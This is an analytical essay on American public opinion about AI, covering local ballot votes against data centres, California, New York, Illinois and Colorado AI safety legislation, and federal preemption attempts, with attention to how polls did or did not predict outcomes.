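In September 2025 the council of Harwood, a town of about 940 people, rezoned 320 acres for a data centre built by the Texas company Applied Digital. Residents heard about it roughly three weeks before construction began, according to Michael Swartz, a software developer who lives there. Harwood's mayor and the mayor of nearby Fargo had both signed nondisclosure agreements with the company that July (Rogelberg 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). Swartz and other residents formed a group, Voices of Harwood, and wrote an amendment to the town charter that would have required an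 independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large industrial project.

Harwood's amendment lost by 325 votes to 105. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that it would not have affected the Applied Digital site, and that the mayor argued it would burden other businesses and be too expensive for so small a city. Opponents of GM labels and background checks had won with similar arguments about cost and scope, and this one worked even though many people in Harwood were unhappy about the data centre. The result is therefore weak evidence that people there were voting for data centres.

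Clarksville is a better counterexample. In July its council authorised up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre owned by the company Serverfarm. The town would lease the project to the developers and accept agreed payments in place of taxes. Opponents collected 425 signatures against each of the two ordinances. Construction was well under way when voters approved the bonds on December 1, according to Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, points out that this was not a direct vote on whether to build the data centre. Rejecting the bonds would have put the payments at risk without necessarily removing the building.

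Campaign spending is the biggest gap in the record. Neither Bonatesta nor Lundry gives figures for it, so it is unclear whether any developer advertised as heavily as the food and seed companies had in California. In Harwood, the mayor made most of the public case against the amendment, although Applied Digital says it holds town halls and one-to-one meetings before it builds. Few of these majorities are likely to have faced six weeks of television advertisements about lost jobs and tax revenue. They may soon, because AI companies are now promoting data centres with promises of local benefits. The AI Policy Institute found that more voters would accept a local data centre with safeguards than would ban it, which suggests that opinion could shift if the offer is good enough.

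### Why people acted on this opinion

People have no obvious way to act on most of their opinions about AI, but they can oppose a data centre planned near them. In Clarksville, opposition began only after developers started clearing trees, according to Platt (2026), in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*. Until then, the project was abstract to most residents.

Voters also associate data centres with higher electricity bills. When TrueDot, a polling firm, asked 1,952 registered voters in late October what worried them most about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bill. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that people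 brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, knocked on a door. The argument about household costs, which had defeated GM labels, supported regulation in the case of data centres.

The decision was also local, and a few hundred signatures could put a question on a small town's ballot. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Organisers also shared what they had learned. Conserve Ohio, a campaign against data centres, helped draft ballot language in many towns, and nine Ohio communities passed versions of its proposed statewide limit, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

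Opposing data centres also let voters keep their town as it was. This mattered more than whether they had to mark yes or no, since opponents did about as well on full bans, which needed a yes, as on specific projects, where stopping the project needed a no. In votes on nuclear plants, people similarly refused to close running reactors and agreed not to build more. Harwood and Clarksville, the two towns where the industry's side won, both had a data centre under construction.

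### What the record can prove

Forty wins out of 41 is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose that opposition to a local data centre averages 70% across American towns, and that most towns are within 8 points of that (both figures invented). A town would have to be more than 20 points below average to vote the other way, and fewer than one in a hundred would be. The wins therefore add little to what the polls already showed about which side has the majority, but they do show that the majority holds when people actually vote.

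The towns that voted were also not a random sample, because votes took place only where enough angry residents asked for one or officials thought the question needed settling. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents gathered about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, so the question never reached voters. In Independence, also in Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives could not be put to a referendum. In Ohio, organisers of a statewide amendment to prohibit data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts needed 413,487 signatures by July to reach the 2026 ballot, and are now aiming for 2027.

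The small size of the electorates is a lesser problem. Morgan County, Illinois, voted 88% for restrictions, with more than 10,000 ballots cast, and support stood at 83% in Alhambra, a Californian city of 80,000, with votes still to count. CBS's exit poll found majorities opposed to a local data centre in cities, suburbs and rural areas, and among both Republicans (62%) and Democrats (87%).

The larger limit of this evidence is that the measures governed land, power use and tax breaks, and a town that bans data centres does not restrict how anyone trains or uses AI. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, nevertheless saw a connection with AI when he spoke at the Newsweek event on November 10. He traced voters' frustration to long-standing distrust of the big technology companies, and thought that AI executives' own warnings about lost jobs and other dangers had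 added to it.

Some evidence supports him. Gallup's respondents were less willing to have an AI data centre nearby than a nuclear plant. Ordinary objections to noise and traffic can't easily explain this, although a nuclear plant does supply electricity, while a data centre uses it. Respondents to Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's survey also had little trust in large technology companies on data centres.

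But anxiety about AI should affect people's view of data centres anywhere, and in New Jersey opposition was 25 points higher for a voter's own town than for the country, so that part of the opposition is about location. The 40% who objected even at a national level could include people worried about AI, the grid or their bills. In TrueDot's survey, harm from AI came well behind electricity costs, though OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer a complaint it can answer by paying for its own power. Persily is probably right that AI anxiety added to the vote, but most of these majorities would have existed without it.

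### What politicians did

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres by two to one and, on the same day, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice-mayor, for approving one for Meta. No candidate for Congress faced such a clear test. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but answers to such questions depend heavily on how they are asked. TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said they had.

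Candidates acted as though the higher figure were correct. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's advertisements called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio", and in August a memo from the Republican Senate campaign committee reportedly described the issue as an anchor around the opponent's neck. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who beat Governor Greg Abbott, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wanted to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, whose projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

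The first responses after the election were mostly demands and promises, because many of the winners take office only in January 2027. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey predicted so many subpoenas for technology executives that they would need to "plant new forests" for the paper. Conserve Ohio pressed the outgoing legislature for a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year. Local officials could move faster, and on November 4, the day after the vote, the select board in Hollis, Maine, lowered the size threshold in its proposed moratorium on data centres to 2,500 square feet, a tenth of the original.

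## AI laws: what legislatures did with the majorities

Towns have banned data centres by direct vote, but state legislatures and governors have written the rules on how companies build and test AI. The president and some members of Congress have tried to override those rules. Pollsters usually found large majorities for the state bills they asked about, but one governor vetoed such a bill, another rewrote one before signing it, and Colorado's legislature replaced its law before it took effect.

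### SB 1047 and the fight over its polls

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled, and they could have been liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million training a model.

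Both sides commissioned polls that summer, with very different results.

| Who worded the question, 2024 | Support | Oppose | Neutral or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (AIPI), for regulation, July | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI, early August | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, against the bill, August | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| AIPI with a critic of the bill, September | 62% | 25% | 13% |

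The Chamber's question described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI. It included warnings that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that burdensome rules could drive jobs out of California, but no argument in favour. The Chamber told The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, that the question came from the language of the bill. However, a small startup does not spend $100 million training one model. Wiener said the poll described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

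AIPI's own questions gave arguments from both sides, but critics distrusted them because AIPI campaigns for regulation. So its director, Daniel Colson, wrote the September questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the answers of 1,018 likely voters. After one argument from each side, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. After further arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the poll named prominent people and groups on each side, the supporters' lead shrank to 15 points, 48% to 33%.

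Support fell most among Democrats, from 68% on the first question to 50% on the last, compared with a drop from 53% to 47% among Republicans. The last question named two Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed, among the opponents and Elon Musk among the supporters. The later questions asked whose side people agreed with more, which probably accounts for part of the drop, but a majority that had looked bipartisan still shrank when party figures took sides.

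The Chamber's poll is useless as a measure of opinion on the real bill. It is more informative as a preview of a hostile campaign, because the advertisements against GM labels did not have to be balanced either. Even with that wording, less than half of respondents were opposed.

Both sides used these figures to try to influence a few officials. The Chamber got its result into a Politico newsletter on California politics before publishing the full poll. AIPI announced its early August poll as evidence that voters wanted the bill left alone, while Anthropic was asking for changes. Legislators made many of Anthropic's changes anyway, and the company then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

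The bill passed easily, with an early Assembly tally of 41 to 9 and only one vote against a previous version in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Pelosi and eight Democratic members of Congress had urged him to, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist with close ties to him. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", which suggests the bill was too weak. The Chamber, which thanked him, thought the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

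Voters had little chance to respond. Newsom was in his last term as governor, and legislators did not try to override his veto. California's legislature has not overridden a veto for more than forty years.

### A lighter law and its copies

Public opinion did make it hard for legislators to leave AI unregulated. In August 2024 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member, told KQED that the public and lawmakers were "not going to go for another go-round of no regulation". After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along those lines. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

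SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but lets them release a model that their own tests suggest is dangerous. SB 1047 would have forbidden such releases and required yearly outside audits.

| Bill | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Forbids releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 72 hours | Yes | Vetoed in September 2024 |
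| California SB 53 | 15 days | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 72 hours | Yes | Rewritten before signing |
| New York RAISE Act, as agreed | 72 hours | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | No | Signed July 2026 |

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*, described the act as requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks before releasing their products. He reported that a poll that month by Beacon Research, the firm he works for, found 84% of New Yorkers in favour and 8% against. He called this a political opportunity for Governor Kathy Hochul.

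In December Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with the wording of SB 53, according to Lapowsky in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Her version dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, lengthened the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days and lowered the penalties, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. The American Prospect reported that technology interests that favoured this language had held fundraisers for her in the preceding weeks. Parents wrote to her on December 12 asking her to sign the act as passed. Some of them had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025).

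The sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, won back some of what Hochul had removed, but not the release ban. The December 19 deal kept the 72-hour deadline and created a state office to oversee developers, funded by fees on them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). The amendment that carried out the deal is 455 lines long, more than twice the length of the original, and copies large sections of SB 53 nearly word for word, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California.

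Hochul faced re-election in 2026 and could truthfully say she had signed the RAISE Act. Very few of the 84% would have known that the law no longer stopped a company from releasing a model that had failed its tests.

Illinois legislators started from the same template and made it stricter. Their law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year, the first such requirement in any state. It passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). TechNet, a lobby of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without a national standard, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Most of the law takes effect in 2027, and the audits start in 2028 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

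The auditors check whether a company is following its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a company could follow its plan fully and still release something risky. The law also bars Illinois towns and cities from adding their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. Its representative told Illinois senators that it preferred a federal law but thought that matching laws in three large states could help set a national direction. Sponsors estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. The food companies had come to support a federal labelling law for a similar reason, since one set of rules costs less to follow than several.

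### Colorado: a law that never took effect

Colorado's AI Act went further than these laws and affected more businesses. It covered AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers of these systems and companies using them had to take care that the systems did not discriminate. The companies using them also had to assess the systems' risks and report to the attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations. A month later he, the attorney general and the law's main sponsor published a letter promising to revise it.

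An attempt to amend Colorado's AI Act failed in the 2025 session, and Governor Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that August. *Colorado's AI Act* (Simon, 2025) quotes an Axios count that more than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to work on one bill, in a state with 100 legislators. Negotiators had the outline of a deal on the Sunday night, but it collapsed the next day over how far developers and users should share liability for discrimination. Legislators only postponed the law's start date, from February to June 30, 2026.

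Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original act, defended it by saying that "poll after poll after poll" showed consumers wanted the legislature to act on AI, according to Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation* (2025). Simon thought the law had come out of the session stronger because extensive lobbying had won only a four-month delay. He called it "remarkably difficult to undo", but the legislature undid most of it nine months later.

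Polis set up a working group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, according to Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*, and the group's draft became SB 189. While legislators waited for the bill, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the suit, the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law under a December 2025 presidential order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

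SB 189 passed in under two weeks, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). It removed the duty to avoid discrimination, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. Companies must still tell people when an automated system materially influences such a decision, explain a refusal, correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person review the outcome. Only the attorney general can sue, and a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains.

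A coalition of unions and consumer groups called the new law a good first step, so its passage was only a partial defeat for supporters of regulation. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and main sponsor of both laws, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" in 2024.

Even the weaker law may not be enforced for a while. It is due to start on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general has agreed not to pursue violations of the old law or its replacement that happen before the court rules on xAI's request to block enforcement, or within two weeks after the ruling. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules to file that request (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, order, 2026). The state was still holding a hearing on the rules in late October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Jordan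 Mills, 2026).

Colorado had a committed sponsor, polls he could cite and a two-year head start, but the legislature still narrowed the law. Nothing suggests that Coloradans changed their minds about regulating AI. The employers, lenders and hospitals that would have had to carry out the assessments took part in the negotiations, while the general public did not. Other legislatures have also retreated, including Utah's, which narrowed its AI disclosure law in 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

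### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

Technology companies had a more ambitious goal in Washington. They wanted to stop the states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by one vote. The bill contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

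Opponents then drew attention to the provision. Common Sense Media campaigns on children and technology, and its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed the provision, including Republicans by 50% to 31%. In the same poll, 70% agreed that Congress should not block state laws because doing so could weaken protections for children online, but the question itself gave them that reason to agree. 52% also said they would be less likely to support the budget bill because of the provision, which is hard to believe, since few people judge a bill on taxes and Medicaid by one clause about AI.

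On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, and so makes the vote look like a bigger victory for public opinion than it was. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with the provision's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, to cut it to five years and exempt some child-safety laws. She then withdrew from the deal because she thought it would still endanger children and the musicians whom a Tennessee law protects from AI imitations. After that, supporters had no reason to defend the moratorium, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

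Voters were probably not the senators' main concern either. Forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC, and so did 17 Republican governors, who objected to Washington taking over their states' powers. Child-safety groups and Trump's ally Steve Bannon also lobbied against it. A Republican senator could therefore oppose it without seeming to side with Democrats. The vote matched the poll majority, but senators had plenty of reasons to vote that way regardless of the polls.

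The moratorium's opponents also had the easier task because they only had to keep existing law in place. In Monroe's studies of federal policy, majorities that opposed a change won far more often than majorities that wanted one.

### Preemption without a statute

House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill later that year and gave up in early December 2025. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of the federal broadband fund, which the administration has also used against California's net neutrality law.

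In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's wherever they conflicted. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has argued throughout that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law, but courts have not yet settled the question.

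Despite the threats, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). Since October, for instance, Connecticut has required employers to say in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, federal rules would have required leading developers to undergo audits twice a year. Unions and consumer groups attacked the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

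Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On November 19 Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that they would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. The House that meets in January will have a Democratic majority, which makes her version more likely to advance there. No federal statute currently overrides state AI laws.

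Polls can't settle whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI, because the answer depends on the choices the question offers. In the Chamber's *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo SB 1047* (2024), 51% wanted AI safety handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level. A month later, AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 47% said it should, while 34% wanted only the federal government to act.

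### Whether support predicted which bills passed

The size of the majority poorly predicted what happened to these bills. SB 1047 had 62% support in the fairest poll, but the governor vetoed it. The RAISE Act had 84% support and lost its strictest provision. Colorado legislators passed a strong law, then voted 57 to 6 to replace it with a weak one. A supporter of "more AI regulation" could have approved of either vote.

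The largest developers' positions predicted the outcomes better than the polls did. SB 1047 failed with OpenAI and Google against it, SB 53 passed with Anthropic's endorsement, and SB 315 passed with the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic. These are only a handful of cases in Democratic-run states, and the companies supported the later bills partly because legislators had already removed what they disliked. Legislators could still go beyond what the industry preferred, as they did with the Illinois audits, which TechNet opposed, and New York's 72-hour deadline. The industry can also lose outright, as it did on the moratorium, which much of it wanted.

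Narrow transparency laws fared better than broader bills that polled just as well. They required little new work from large developers, most of which already published some account of their safety testing. They exempt smaller companies from most duties, so opponents have few sympathetic victims to feature in advertisements. Poll respondents who want rules for AI companies will also count these laws as a success. Colorado's law had none of these advantages, because it applied to thousands of ordinary employers and lenders as well as AI companies.

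The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further than the poll majority wanted and has not become law. In AIPI's poll, 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, which is a condition rather than a ban. Only 21% preferred even a temporary ban to mandatory safety standards, and a legislator should expect that level of support for a ban once a milder bill is on offer. The magazine Reason has argued that the act's list of forbidden traits would make today's AI illegal. Since most Americans now use AI, opponents could tell them that the ban would take it away.
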